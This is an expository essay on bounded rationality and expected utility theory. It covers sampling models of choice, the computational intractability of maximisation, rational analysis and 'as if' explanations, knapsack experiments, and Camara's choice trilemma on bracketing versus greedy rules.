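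Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance suggests a defence of expected utility theory. Someone who chooses an option with lower expected utility might be able to maximise expected utility but have slipped because she was tired or in a hurry, just as a speaker who knows the grammar may lose track of a long sentence.

This defence can excuse any failure. By the same reasoning, a beginner at chess would count as a perfect player whose mistakes are all performance errors.

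van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, make a more precise objection. Suppose a psychologist claims that people compute one function, but that they do so by a procedure which actually computes another. For every problem where the functions differ, the two claims make conflicting predictions, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. The psychologist should instead say that people compute whatever function the procedure computes. van Rooij and colleagues treat approximation separately, but only if there is a bound on how far the output can be from the correct one, which may itself be hard to guarantee. Without a bound, they call the procedure a *heuristic*, and the objection applies. They accept that the original function can still serve as a working hypothesis until someone finds the real one.

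The objection seems right about the rule of thumb. The description "it picks the option with the highest payoff in the most likely state" is simple and exact, and it predicts the agent's choices better than expected utility does. The objection is less convincing for the sampling agent, whose probability of taking A depends on how many states it draws. An exact description would have to list a different function for each number of draws, and the list wouldn't explain why the probability approaches 1 as the number of draws grows. It does so because A has the higher expected utility. Both descriptions are therefore worth keeping, provided we don't use expected utility to predict what the agent will do with three draws.

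The competence defence becomes testable if its defenders say in advance what causes the errors and what would reduce them. More time is an obvious candidate, since few people can find the prime factors of 82,717 in ten seconds but many could in an hour with pencil and paper. Higher stakes should reduce errors that come from laziness, but even a £1 million prize wouldn't enable most people to factor that number in ten seconds. Practice should reduce the errors of a shopkeeper who does sums in her head.

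To count as an approximate maximiser, an agent must also get closer to maximising as it gets more practice or time to think. Suppose an agent follows the rule of thumb, but 30% of the time it reaches for B and takes A by accident. It loses 0.98 per choice on average. With practice it stops slipping, and its loss rises to 1.4, because it has become better at following a rule that doesn't maximise expected utility. Similarly, if someone becomes more attached to her choices in Ellsberg's paradox the longer she thinks about them, a lack of thinking time isn't what keeps her from maximising.

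Some evidence suggests that cognitive limits matter. In the experiments that Echenique and colleagues analysed, younger people and those with higher cognitive ability came closer to maximising expected utility. We would expect this if the defence were right, but comparing different people doesn't show that any one of them would come closer with more time or practice.

### Sampling preferences until confident

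Two models published in 2018 are built on expected utility but produce choices that violate its axioms. In *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, Navarro-Martinez, Isoni and colleagues describe a decision maker with a set of preferences, each of which conforms to expected utility theory. She samples repeatedly from this set, accumulating evidence for and against the options, and stops when the evidence for one of them reaches her desired level of confidence. The model also covers her response times and how confident she feels.

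A toy version shows how violations can arise. Alice, Bob and Carol, the board members whose majority votes formed a cycle, each had transitive preferences among plans X, Y and Z. Suppose they are instead three moods of one person. To compare two plans, she repeatedly samples a mood, with each equally likely, counts its vote, and chooses the first plan to get three votes ahead. Two of the three moods prefer X to Y, so she chooses X over Y with probability 8/9. She also chooses Y over Z, and Z over X, with probability 8/9 each. Her usual choices therefore violate transitivity, although each mood satisfies all the axioms.

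These choices take her seven samples on average. If her moods were evenly split between two plans, she would need nine and would be equally likely to choose either. This shows how such a model can connect slow decisions with unpredictable ones.

More deliberation makes her violate the axioms more reliably. If she waits until one plan is five votes ahead, the probability of each choice in the cycle rises from 89% to 97%. The violations arise because her moods disagree, and sampling them more thoroughly doesn't remove the disagreement. So although expected utility theory is true of each of her moods, it isn't an idealisation of her choices in the way that a frictionless plane is an idealisation of a sliding block.

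### Imagining extreme outcomes

A terrible car crash comes to mind more easily than an ordinary drive home. *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* (Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues, 2018) argues that thinking of extreme events more readily can be a good use of limited time. The paper's agent has a single utility function and estimates expected utility by imagining outcomes. If it imagined outcomes only as often as they occur, it would usually miss a rare disaster when it had time to imagine only a few. So it imagines extreme outcomes more often than they occur, and gives each one less weight to compensate.

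Write *p* for an outcome's real probability and *q* for the probability that the agent imagines it on a given draw. Each imagined outcome gets a weight of *w* = *p*/*q*, and the estimate is the weighted average

Σ *w* × *u* / Σ *w*,

where *u* is the outcome's utility and the sums run over the draws. The agent could use many different values of *q*. In earlier work, Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu made *q* proportional to *p* × *d*, where *d* is the distance between the outcome's utility and the expected utility. This works best when there are many draws. For an agent that makes only *s* draws, Nobandegani and colleagues multiply by a further factor,

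√(1 + 1/(*d*√*s*)),

which makes ordinary outcomes come up somewhat more often and approaches 1 as *s* grows. They derive it by minimising an upper bound on the estimate's mean squared error, which combines its bias and its variance.

Suppose utility is money, and the agent can have 10 for certain or a 10% chance of 100. Relative to the certain 10, the gamble gains 90 with probability 0.1 and loses 10 with probability 0.9, so the average difference is zero. If the agent makes two draws, the formula gives it a 49% chance of imagining a win on each draw and a 51% chance of imagining a loss. It gambles if it imagines two wins, and also if it imagines one of each, because the weights then almost balance but slightly favour the gamble. It declines only if it imagines two losses, so it gambles 74% of the time.

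When the choice is between 90 for certain and a 90% chance of 100, the weights instead favour the certain 90, and the agent takes it about 74% of the time. With losses in place of gains, both tendencies reverse. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found this *fourfold pattern* in people. They tend to take risks to win unlikely gains or avoid likely losses, but avoid risk when gains are likely or losses unlikely. Nobandegani and colleagues reproduced the pattern with two draws, using a utility function based on Kahneman and Tversky's own theory.

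This agent's usual choices don't fit any utility function. By the same calculation, it usually prefers 70 for certain to a 70% chance of 100, and 49 for certain to a 70% chance of 70, but prefers a 49% chance of 100 to 49 for certain. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0. The first preference requires u(70) to be more than 0.7 × u(100), and the second requires u(49) to be more than 0.7 × u(70). Together they require u(49) to be more than 0.49 × u(100), but the third preference requires it to be less.

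These choices don't lower the agent's expected payoff, because the two options in each pair have the same expected value. If we offer it 10.20 for certain instead of 10, it still gambles on the 10% chance of 100 about three times in four, but each gamble lowers its expected payoff by only 0.20. The agent therefore violates the axioms systematically but loses little expected payoff.

The bias and variance of this agent's estimates both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*s*, so with enough draws it will almost always take the better option if there is one. But it may not improve steadily. Nobandegani and colleagues predict that people who draw a single sample will behave much like people who draw a great many. In the example, the agent is close to indifferent with one draw, gambling 49% of the time, and strongly prefers the gamble only when it takes a second. So we can't assume, in an experiment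 such as the one in *Sample-based Variant of Expected Utility Explains Effects of Time Pressure*, that every extra moment of thought brings people closer to the maximum. Unlike the woman with three moods, though, this agent has a single expected utility for each option, and its estimates approach that value as it samples more.

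## What if no efficient procedure could maximise expected utility?

An agent whose choices improve as it samples more may still need more samples than it could draw in a lifetime. Computer scientists have good reason to think that, for some kinds of problem, every procedure guaranteed to find the best answer becomes impractically slow as the problem grows. If maximising expected utility is such a problem, then when we call an agent a maximiser, we may be saying it does something no brain or machine could do.

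### NP-hard problems

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, a procedure that takes *n*² steps for *n* items would process 100 items in a hundred-thousandth of a second, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would run for about 40 trillion years. A problem is *tractable* if some procedure solves every instance of it in polynomial time, meaning in at most *k* × *n*ᶜ steps for some fixed numbers *k* and *c*. Otherwise it is *intractable*.

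Some answers are easy to check but seem hard to find. If someone has coloured a map with three crayons, we can quickly check whether any neighbouring regions match. But nobody knows a fast method for deciding whether any given map can be coloured so that none do. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, imagine a parent who has to schedule meetings, shopping and dental appointments. She discovers an easy way to turn any scheduling task into a map, so that a correct colouring of the map translates back into a workable schedule. If colouring maps were easy, she could give the maps to her child, and her scheduling would be easy too. So if scheduling is hard, colouring must also be hard. Such translations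 exist between real computational problems. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a fast procedure for one NP-hard problem would give us fast procedures for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such procedure exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, and every claim that an NP-hard problem is intractable depends on it.

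A problem isn't NP-hard just because it has a huge number of possible answers. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, but one can sort it with fewer than 300 comparisons.

### Where expected utility becomes hard

When an agent has a table of probabilities and utilities like the one for options A and B, finding the best option takes little more work than reading the table. But realistic tables are enormous. *Bounded Rationality* considers a robot with opinions about only 50 logically independent propositions, which can be true or false in 2⁵⁰ (1,125,899,906,842,624) combinations. The robot needs a probability and a utility for each combination. That makes 2,251,799,813,685,247 numbers, since the last probability follows from the others.

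The robot can store far fewer numbers if its opinions have some structure. Suppose warm weather makes it more likely that a window is open and that people are in the street, but once the robot knows the weather, learning whether the window is open doesn't change the probability it gives to people being in the street. The robot then needs five probabilities instead of seven. If 49 propositions all depend on the weather in this way and on nothing else, 99 probabilities are enough for all 50. A *Bayesian network* is a compact description of this kind, which records which propositions depend directly on which others. The robot can also store fewer utilities. If it cares about 20 of the propositions and their values add up, it needs 40 numbers instead of about a million.

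However, a compact description that saves storage requires more calculation. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing probabilities from a Bayesian network is NP-hard, and a bet on a map with 20 regions illustrates why. Someone colours each region at random with one of three crayons, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, equally likely colourings. The agent can choose a bet that pays 1 if the colouring is correct, meaning that no two neighbours match, or a guaranteed payoff equal to half the probability of any single colouring. The bet has the higher expected utility if the map has at least one correct colouring, and is worthless otherwise. An agent that always maximised expected utility would therefore take the bet exactly when a correct colouring exists. If it could do this in polynomial time for maps of every size, it could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

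Planning adds difficulty because the agent has to consider sequences of events. With 100 possible states of the world at each of ten moments, there are 10²⁰ possible histories. If each state depends only on the one before, about 90,000 probabilities are enough to describe them all. But an agent that sees only part of each state must still decide what it would do after every sequence of observations, and *Bounded Rationality* reports that exact maximisation usually remains intractable. *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) gives planning, vision, drawing analogies and understanding language as examples of abilities that researchers have described with intractable functions.

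### Aerodynamics and the bird

Many psychologists who use such functions don't regard intractability as a problem. They follow a method John Anderson called *rational analysis*. The researcher specifies an agent's goals and environment, makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits, derives the optimal behaviour, and tests whether the agent behaves that way. Chater and Oaksford (2000), in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, defend this as the standard way of explaining behaviour in psychology, economics and the study of animals.

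They accept that the optimal function is typically intractable. But in a passage that van Rooij and colleagues quote, they argue that the function is a tool for the theorist, not part of the agent's mental equipment. Aerodynamics helps explain why birds can fly, but birds know no aerodynamics, and the difficulty of its calculations doesn't stop them from flying. Similarly, people need algorithms that succeed, but they don't need to be able to do the calculations that show why.

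Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, distinguish *rational calculation*, in which the mind carries out the operations of logic, probability or decision theory, from *rational description*, in which behaviour approximately matches their results. One of their examples is Take-the-Best, a rule for judging which of two German cities is larger. It checks features such as having a football team, starting with the most informative, and bases its judgement on the first feature that only one of the cities has. The rule ignores most of the information, yet in simulations by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein it did as well as a standard statistical method that uses all of it. Chater and colleagues think we need rational norms to explain why such a rule works, even if nobody who uses it calculates anything.

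### Five readings of "as if"

On this view, people behave as if they computed the optimal function. Van Rooij and colleagues (2018) distinguish five things this might mean and argue that none makes an intractable function a plausible description of what people do.

People might arrive at the best option by a physical process that isn't computation. Van Rooij and colleagues doubt that Chater and Oaksford mean this, though the bird analogy may suggest it, and reply that NP-hardness doesn't depend on the kind of machine. It applies equally to neural networks and to other physical systems we know how to describe. Claims that soap bubbles or folding proteins solve NP-hard problems quickly haven't stood up. Quantum computers probably can't do it either, though this is widely believed rather than proved. The bird analogy also breaks down because a maximiser has to produce the answer to the hard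 problem in decision theory, which is the best option. The hard calculation in aerodynamics is the theorist's prediction of how the air will flow, which the bird never has to produce.

If a function is intractable, no algorithm computes it in polynomial time for all inputs, whether it runs unconsciously, spreads activity through a network or samples at random. Researchers often defend sampling models by proving that they converge on the right function, but those proofs assume unlimited resources. Van Rooij and colleagues say that when such models run quickly in practice, it is because the researchers have tried them on inputs from an easier part of the problem.

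Evolution or learning might have done the computing in advance. If evolution only discovered which function is worth computing, each person still has to compute it. Storing the right answer for every situation would leave nothing to compute, but people constantly understand new sentences and face new choices, and an agent whose situations differ in 50 yes-or-no features would need a table with 2⁵⁰ entries. Stored answers are plausible for a reflex or a choice someone makes every morning, but Chater and Oaksford concede that flexible behaviour may need some computation on the spot.

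People might also use heuristics, but a heuristic computes a different function from expected utility maximisation, so the two descriptions make conflicting predictions. These conflicts are not confined to a few inputs. Van Rooij and colleagues showed in 2010 that a fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must fail on infinitely many inputs, unless P = NP. If it failed on only finitely many, we could add a table of corrections and get a fast procedure that never failed, which is impossible unless P = NP.

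This result is weaker than it sounds. A heuristic might fail on infinitely many inputs without failing on any that a person could meet, because all its failures might involve billions of propositions. NP-hardness also doesn't strictly imply anything about a finite set of inputs, since a large enough table could store the answers to all of them. But the result does mean we can't assume that a procedure that does well on small laboratory tasks will do well on bigger ones. Anyone who thinks it will should explain what makes the bigger ones manageable.

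The remaining possibility is that people use approximation algorithms, which guarantee an answer within some distance of the right one. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that many NP-hard problems are just as hard to approximate.

### Why approximating can be as hard as maximising

An agent can save effort by accepting a slightly worse option in some problems, though not necessarily in all. In the bet on the map, a small error is almost harmless, and sampling works well. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, 738 draws are enough to estimate an option's expected utility to within 0.05 with 95% probability, however many propositions are involved.

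Now suppose a lamp lights whenever the random colouring is correct, and also lights by mistake with one hundredth of the probability of any single colouring. After seeing the lamp light, the agent chooses between 0.5 for certain and a bet that pays 1 if the colouring is correct. If the map has any correct colourings, the probability that the bet pays is at least 99%. If it has none, the probability is 0. An agent that could estimate this probability to within 0.49 would therefore know whether the map can be coloured. Choosing the wrong option lowers its expected payoff by at least 0.49, so even guaranteeing a loss smaller than that is NP-hard.

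Sampling fails here because the agent has to discard every imagined colouring for which the lamp stays dark. On a 20-region map with only six correct colourings, the lamp would light about once in 580 million draws. An agent in this world would hardly ever see the lamp light, so its mistakes would reduce its average utility only slightly. But any detailed piece of evidence is improbable beforehand, including the exact arrangement of objects on a desk, so the difficulty isn't limited to freak events.

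Having many options can also make approximation hard. Suppose a host wants to invite the largest possible group of people who all know one another. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time procedure can guarantee a group even a tenth as large as the best one. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, contrast this with the *knapsack problem* of choosing which items to pack within a limit. That problem is also NP-hard, but polynomial-time procedures can come as close to the best value as one likes.

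The NP-hardness of exact maximisation therefore doesn't show that approximate maximisation is impossible, but we can't assume that it is easy either. Van Rooij and colleagues consider problems like the knapsack problem exceptions and put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that people approximate an intractable function. This seems fair, but the burden is much easier to meet for one kind of choice than for all choices at once.

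### Restricting the problem

Van Rooij and colleagues propose revising the computational-level description by restricting it to the inputs people normally face. A function that is intractable for arbitrary inputs may be tractable for this narrower set.

For example, suppose a traveller is waiting at the 50th station on a railway line. Her train left the first station on time. At each later station, the probability that it is on time is 0.9 if it was on time at the previous station and 0.2 if it was late there. Catching the train is worth 10 to her if it is on time and nothing if it is late. Taking a taxi is worth 6.

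She could list every combination of on time and late at the 48 stations in between, but there are about 281 trillion of them. Fortunately, each station depends only on the one before it. If *p* is the probability that the train is on time at one station, the probability for the next is

0.9 × *p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*).

Starting from 1, this gives 0.9, then 0.83, then 0.781, and after 49 short calculations, 0.667 for her own station. The train's expected utility is about 6.67, so she should wait for it. Doubling the length of the line would only double the work.

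This shortcut depends on how the stations are connected. If a delay could depend on any combination of earlier delays, the traveller would have to keep track of them all. The *treewidth* of a network measures, roughly, how far its connections are from being local in this way. Kwisthout and van Rooij give a method for finding the most probable explanation of some evidence. Its running time grows in proportion to *c*ʷ × *n*, where *n* is the number of variables, *c* is the number of values each can take, and *w* is the treewidth. With 50 two-valued variables, this product is 100 for a treewidth of 1, 51,200 for a treewidth of 10, and 55 trillion for a treewidth of 40. The difficulty comes from the treewidth, so a network with many variables need not be difficult if its treewidth is small.

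A psychologist who follows this approach first checks whether the proposed function is intractable. If it is, she puts plausible limits on the inputs and tries to prove that the restricted function is tractable. If no plausible limits work, she revises her assumptions about the agent's goals and environment. van Rooij and colleagues accept a sixth meaning of "as if" for agents that pass this test. In this sense, people act as if they computed the unrestricted function because the two functions agree within the normal range of inputs, though we have no reason to expect them to agree outside it.

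This gives the theory new predictions. Kwisthout and van Rooij mention a model of how listeners work out what a speaker intends. Inference in this model is tractable when one goal is much more probable than the others and the speaker has few aims besides communicating. If the model is right, people should find it harder to understand speakers who have several other aims at once.

The weak point is the evidence about which inputs people normally face. Kwisthout and van Rooij say that a claim of tractability needs such evidence, but their evidence for their own main example is mostly indirect. Nobody has measured the treewidth of the networks in people's heads. They suggest it may be low because limiting treewidth helps computers avoid reading too much into limited data, and human learners seem to avoid this too.

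In the dispute about the bird, the intractability of the optimal function is not a problem if Chater and Oaksford use that function only as a standard for judging algorithms. A theorist can work out the optimum for a few small cases, or prove something about it, and use this to explain why Take-the-Best succeeds. But rational description, as Chater and colleagues define it, is also a claim that behaviour approximately matches the results of a rational calculation. When that claim covers inputs of every kind and size, the hardness results count against it. *Identifying the optimal response is not a necessary step toward explaining function*, a commentary on Oaksford and Chater's work, makes the more radical argument that we can explain what a mental process is good for without finding the optimal response, even when rational analysis is intractable.

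### How people fill a knapsack

In *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (2018), Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski raise the same objection to Savage's version of expected utility theory. They argue that the as-if defence fails because anyone whose choices match the solutions to an intractable problem must somehow have solved it.

They also think that Savage's axioms require too many preferences. They say that ranking the 1,024 sets that can be chosen from ten goods could take up to 102,247,563 comparisons, but that is the number of ways to rank ten items, allowing ties. The 1,024 sets form only 523,776 pairs, and someone with transitive preferences could rank them all with about 10,000 comparisons. The knapsack problem is a better argument because the difficulty there is finding the best set.

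One of their examples has ten items and a weight limit of 265. An obvious approach is the *greedy* rule, which packs items in order of value per unit of weight until the next one doesn't fit. Here it packs five items with a total value of 322. The best choice is three items with a total value of 375, which weigh exactly 265. The greedy rule misses them because it fills the knapsack with small items that leave no room for a large one.

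One measure of a knapsack problem's difficulty is how many items must be packed correctly before the greedy rule can complete the best set. In this example, all three must already be packed. Murawski and Bossaerts gave people problems with 10 to 12 items, five minutes for each, and a computer that added up the values and weights. About 77% of participants found the best set when the greedy rule could find it from the start. When four items had to be packed first, only about 7% did, even though participants put more effort into the harder problems.

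These results are good evidence that people don't always find the best option, and that a mathematical measure of difficulty predicts when they will fail. They provide less evidence about NP-hardness, which concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the problem. Twelve items form only 4,096 sets, and a computer could check them all almost instantly. The success rates also measure how often people chose the best set, not how much value they lost when they didn't. Someone who used the greedy rule in the example above would count as having failed, but would still get 86% of the best possible value. Since fast procedures can come as close as we like to the best value in knapsack problems, the experiment provides little evidence about whether people could maximise approximately.

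Bossaerts and colleagues also consider an agent that learns by random sampling. In the ten-item example there are 82 ways to fill the knapsack, and the agent could try them at random, gradually changing its opinion about which items belong in the best set. They put its chance of finding the best set within 30 tries at about 5%, and the number of tries needed to reach 95% at about 400. If each try has a 1 in 82 chance, as they assume, the correct figures are about 31% and 245 tries. Random sampling is still inefficient, as they conclude, because listing all 82 takes fewer tries and is certain to succeed. Participants did much better than random sampling would have. They tended to start with something like the greedy rule and then search more systematically for improvements. When uncertainty comes from not having worked something out, reasoning about the problem can be more efficient than trying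 answers at random.

### Could evolution have done the hard part?

If people rely on procedures that work only in suitable conditions, something must have matched the procedures to the conditions. Many psychologists credit evolution, and Rich and colleagues examine three theories that do so. According to the first, people make the best use of limited computational resources, partly by using heuristics that evolved. Gigerenzer and others propose an *adaptive toolbox* of simple heuristics, each suited to particular circumstances. According to the third theory, *massive modularity*, the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, each using only a little information. All three theories are meant to guarantee that every decision is tractable.

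Rich and colleagues model evolution as a computational problem. The input specifies a set of situations, how the organism perceives them, and how good each action would be in each situation. The task is to find a mind of the required type whose actions reach a minimum average value without exceeding a limit on costs. They prove that this task is NP-hard for all three types of mind, even if the minimum is well below the best possible. Their proof translates a known NP-hard problem into this one. In the known problem, one must pick groups of three from a list so that everybody belongs to exactly one group.

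Evolution's task is tractable for a classical expected utility maximiser. A program that searches through all the actions and picks the best is short and the same in every environment, so evolution would have little to adjust. But the organism would then face the intractable problem every time it had to act. The result therefore doesn't make it likely that such creatures evolved, and Rich and colleagues don't claim that it does. They conclude that the rival theories have moved the difficult computation from the mind to evolution without showing how evolution could do it.

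Random search probably can't solve NP-hard problems quickly either, so it doesn't help to point out that evolution is random and has no goal. A better reply is that this proof, too, concerns every possible environment. Evolution only had to find some minds that were good enough for the environments that actually existed, and it failed in countless lineages along the way. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly", meaning that the tasks organisms face tend to be ones they can solve. They would also bet that evolution only partly determined how minds choose, and that minds put together their own ways of choosing as they go.

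## Can efficient choices be both near-optimal and consistent with the axioms?

One way to simplify a complicated decision is to split it up and settle each part without regard to the others. Economists call this *narrow choice bracketing*, and it can lead to worse choices. In a 1981 experiment that Ellis and Freeman (2020) describe in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine facing two decisions at once. The first was between gaining $240 for certain and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between losing $750 for certain and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the certain gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is plainly better. When the experimenters offered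 each combination as a single option, everybody chose the better one.

The economist Modibo Camara argues in *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021) that agents with limited computing time have to do something like bracketing if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that many of them would do better by violating the axioms.

### Choices with many parts

In Camara's model, an outcome is a list of numbers, such as an investor's income from each of *n* assets or the amounts of *n* goods in a shopping basket. The agent chooses from *menus* of lotteries over these lists. Some menus offer two complete lotteries. In others, called *product menus*, the agent has a few options for each part of the list and can combine them freely.

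A product menu can take a long time to search even when its description is short. With 50 assets, two options for each, and ten states of the world, 1,000 payoffs describe the whole menu, but there are about 1.1 quadrillion combinations to choose from.

Camara models the agent as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program an ordinary computer can. The machine reads a description of the menu and writes down its choice. Its choice rule is *tractable* if it always finishes in polynomial time, and *rational* if it maximises expected utility for some continuous utility function, one that never jumps when the outcome changes slightly. This function needn't match anything the agent cares about, so even someone who brackets every purchase can count as rational. But the rule must cover every pair of lotteries, and choices between pairs are enough to fix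 the utility function, apart from its zero and unit.

### When the parts are interchangeable

Suppose the agent doesn't care which part a payoff comes from, as an investor might not care which company pays a dividend. Camara's Theorem 1 states that, if P ≠ NP, such an agent can be both rational and tractable only if its utility function is a sum of separate parts:

u(*x*) = f(*x*₁) + f(*x*₂) + … + f(*x*ₙ).

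Each part's contribution to this sum doesn't depend on the other parts, so the agent can decide each one separately. With 50 assets, it compares 50 pairs of options instead of searching through 1.1 quadrillion combinations.

This is a severe restriction. If an investor cares only about total income, her utility function has this form only if it is a straight line, which makes her indifferent to risk. An investor who dislikes risk to her total income therefore can't always maximise expected utility in a reasonable time.

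The source of the difficulty is visible when utility equals the largest payoff, as it might for someone who can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils. Suppose a host must settle many yes-or-no questions about a dinner, such as whether to serve wine and whether to serve fish. Each guest has two wishes, perhaps "wine" and "no fish", and is satisfied if at least one comes true. Satisfying as many guests as possible is an NP-hard problem called MAX 2-SAT.

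We can turn the host's problem into a product menu. For each question, the agent takes a "yes" ticket or a "no" ticket. A guest is then drawn at random, and a ticket pays 1 if its answer is one of that guest's wishes. The largest payoff among the agent's tickets is 1 if the guest is content and 0 otherwise, so the expected utility of a set of tickets is the share of guests who would be content. An agent that could always maximise expected utility in polynomial time could therefore solve the host's problem in polynomial time.

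Other utility functions need a more elaborate menu. If utility is the square of the total payoff, granting both wishes yields 4 and granting one yields 1, although the guest is content either way. Camara therefore divides each guest's turn into three equally likely cases. In the first, each granted wish adds √(2/3), or about 0.82, to the payoff. In the second, the first wish adds 1 if the agent denies it, and the second adds 1 if the agent grants it. The third case swaps the two wishes. The expected utility is then 14/9 whether the agent grants one wish or both, and 2/3 if it grants neither. In the full proof, Camara constructs a suitable menu for every symmetric utility function that isn't a sum.

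### Choosing where to live first

The parts of an outcome often aren't interchangeable. Camara's example is someone choosing where to live, whether to buy sunscreen and whether to buy a winter coat. Sunscreen and coats don't affect each other's value directly, but the value of each depends on where she lives. If she couldn't get sunscreen, she might avoid a sunny city and so need a coat.

She can't decide on each purchase separately, but she can find the best purchases for each city and then choose the city with the best plan. With ten cities and 30 products that she can buy or not, this takes 600 evaluations, even though there are over ten billion combinations. Camara calls methods like this *dynamic choice bracketing*.

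Two parts interact if we can't write utility as one term that ignores the first part plus another that ignores the second. To measure how much the parts interact overall, we draw a dot for each part and join the dots of parts that interact. The *Hadwiger number* is the largest number of dots, all joined to one another, that we can get by deleting dots and merging joined ones. It is 2 for a location and any number of separate products (Camara gives 1, which doesn't fit the definition), and *n* if every part interacts with every other.

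A utility function is *Hadwiger separable* if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of parts. According to Theorem 2, every agent that is both rational and tractable has a utility function of this kind. If the parts are interchangeable, either all of them interact or none do, so the condition reduces to the sum in Theorem 1.

Camara's Theorem 3 states the converse, that expected utility maximisation on product menus is tractable for every Hadwiger separable function. This appears to be wrong. Suppose each part is the colour of a region on a flat map, and utility depends on which neighbours match. Merging regions never produces five that all border one another, so the Hadwiger number is at most 4 however large the map. But an agent that could always maximise this utility could tell whether three colours are enough to colour the map with no two neighbours matching, which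 is an NP-hard problem. The utility function can stay fixed while the map varies, because a large square grid can represent any map if the payoffs make the unneeded borders irrelevant. A limit on treewidth would exclude such maps and still allow the location example. Camara's remaining results don't depend on Theorem 3.

### The choice trilemma

So far, the utility function has been whatever fits the agent's choices. Suppose instead that the agent has its own objective, such as the square root of its total winnings. This objective isn't Hadwiger separable, so no tractable rule always maximises its expected value. The agent might settle for a rule that guarantees a fixed fraction, such as half, of the best expected payoff on every product menu.

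Theorem 4, the *choice trilemma*, shows that for many objectives, including this one, a choice rule can have any two of the following properties but not all three: it is tractable, it guarantees a fixed positive fraction of the best payoff however many parts there are, and it satisfies the expected utility axioms.

For example, suppose a wheel has 102 equally likely numbers and the agent makes 100 decisions about tickets. In the first decision, it chooses between a ticket that pays 1 if the wheel stops on 1 and a ticket that pays 1 if it stops on 101 or 102. In the second, the first ticket pays on 2 instead, and so on up to 100. An agent that brackets narrowly always takes the ticket with two winning numbers. It wins 100 if the wheel stops on 101 or 102 and nothing otherwise, so the expected square root of its winnings is 10 × 2/102, or about 0.20.

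A *greedy* agent makes its decisions in order, counting the tickets it already holds but treating all later ones as worthless. It first takes a ticket for 101 and 102. A second such ticket would raise the square root of its winnings on those numbers from 1 to 1.41, adding 0.83/102 to the expected value. A ticket for number 2 adds 1/102, so the agent takes that instead, and for the same reason it takes the single-number ticket in every later decision. It achieves 101/102, or about 0.99, which is the best possible. The bracketing agent gets a fifth of this, and with 10,000 decisions it would get about 2% of the best possible value.

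Camara's proof constructs a game like this for every rational and tractable agent. Because few parts can interact in such an agent's utility function, there is always a large group of parts that don't interact with one another, and the agent does badly when the wheel pays out on those parts. But the greedy rule guarantees at least half of the best payoff whenever the objective has diminishing returns and never falls as payoffs rise.

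### Why no utility function fits the greedy agent

The greedy agent succeeds, but in doing so it violates the axioms. We can see this from two decisions about a coin, each between a ticket that pays 1 on heads and a ticket that pays 1 on tails.

Suppose the coin is fair and the first ticket has to be heads. The greedy agent then chooses tails for the second, because winning 1 for certain is worth 1 to it and an even chance of winning 2 is worth only 0.71. Write u(1, 0) for the utility of winning on the first ticket but not the second, and so on. If the agent maximises expected utility, this choice implies that

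u(1, 0) + u(0, 1) > u(1, 1) + u(0, 0).

Now suppose that the second ticket has to be heads, the agent can choose the first, and the coin is slightly biased towards heads. The agent ignores the second ticket and chooses heads, however slight the bias. If we let the bias shrink towards zero, these choices imply that

u(1, 1) + u(0, 0) ≥ u(1, 0) + u(0, 1).

No utility function satisfies both conditions, but the agent doesn't do badly. If heads has a probability of 0.51, choosing heads twice gives it 72% of what it could have had by choosing tails first.

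The greedy agent violates the continuity axiom because it acts as if any advantage in the first decision, however small, outweighed everything that depends on the second. No known money pump exploits this violation. The violation is also hard to detect, because if we record finitely many of the agent's choices and none of them are ties, a utility function that gives early decisions enough extra weight will fit them all.

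Some other good procedures depart further from the axioms. An agent could run both the greedy rule and a bracketing rule and take whichever result has the higher expected payoff. It would never do worse than with bracketing alone, but the utility function that fits its choices would change from menu to menu. When the objective is the largest payoff, a procedure that chooses partly at random guarantees about 63% of the best possible value.

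Doing well by an objective and looking like a maximiser can therefore conflict. If we judged the two agents at the wheel by their consistency with the axioms, we would prefer the one that does far worse by its own objective. This also weakens the suggestion that competition or hard experience pushes agents towards satisfying the axioms, because the procedure that helps an agent survive might violate them. Camara concludes that we should define rationality as approximately maximising what an agent cares about, if it cares about anything, rather than exactly maximising a utility function inferred from its choices.

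### How far do the results reach?

The trilemma concerns exact consistency with the axioms on every menu and a guaranteed fraction of the best payoff. It doesn't rule out an agent that is nearly always consistent and does well on average.

In *Tractable Choice*, Camara replies to critics of worst-case analysis by describing a procedure that finds the best option within a minute on 99% of menus but takes a year on the rest. An agent can run the procedure for a minute and choose something else if it hasn't finished. This agent is tractable, but it isn't rational by the usual definition, which requires the best choice every time. So Camara thinks the critics should object to the definition of rationality rather than that of tractability.

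That is a good defence of Theorems 1 and 2. But the trilemma also measures success by the worst menu, which the axioms don't require. How much an agent loses by bracketing depends on which menus it actually faces, and one that seldom meets menus like the wheel may lose little.

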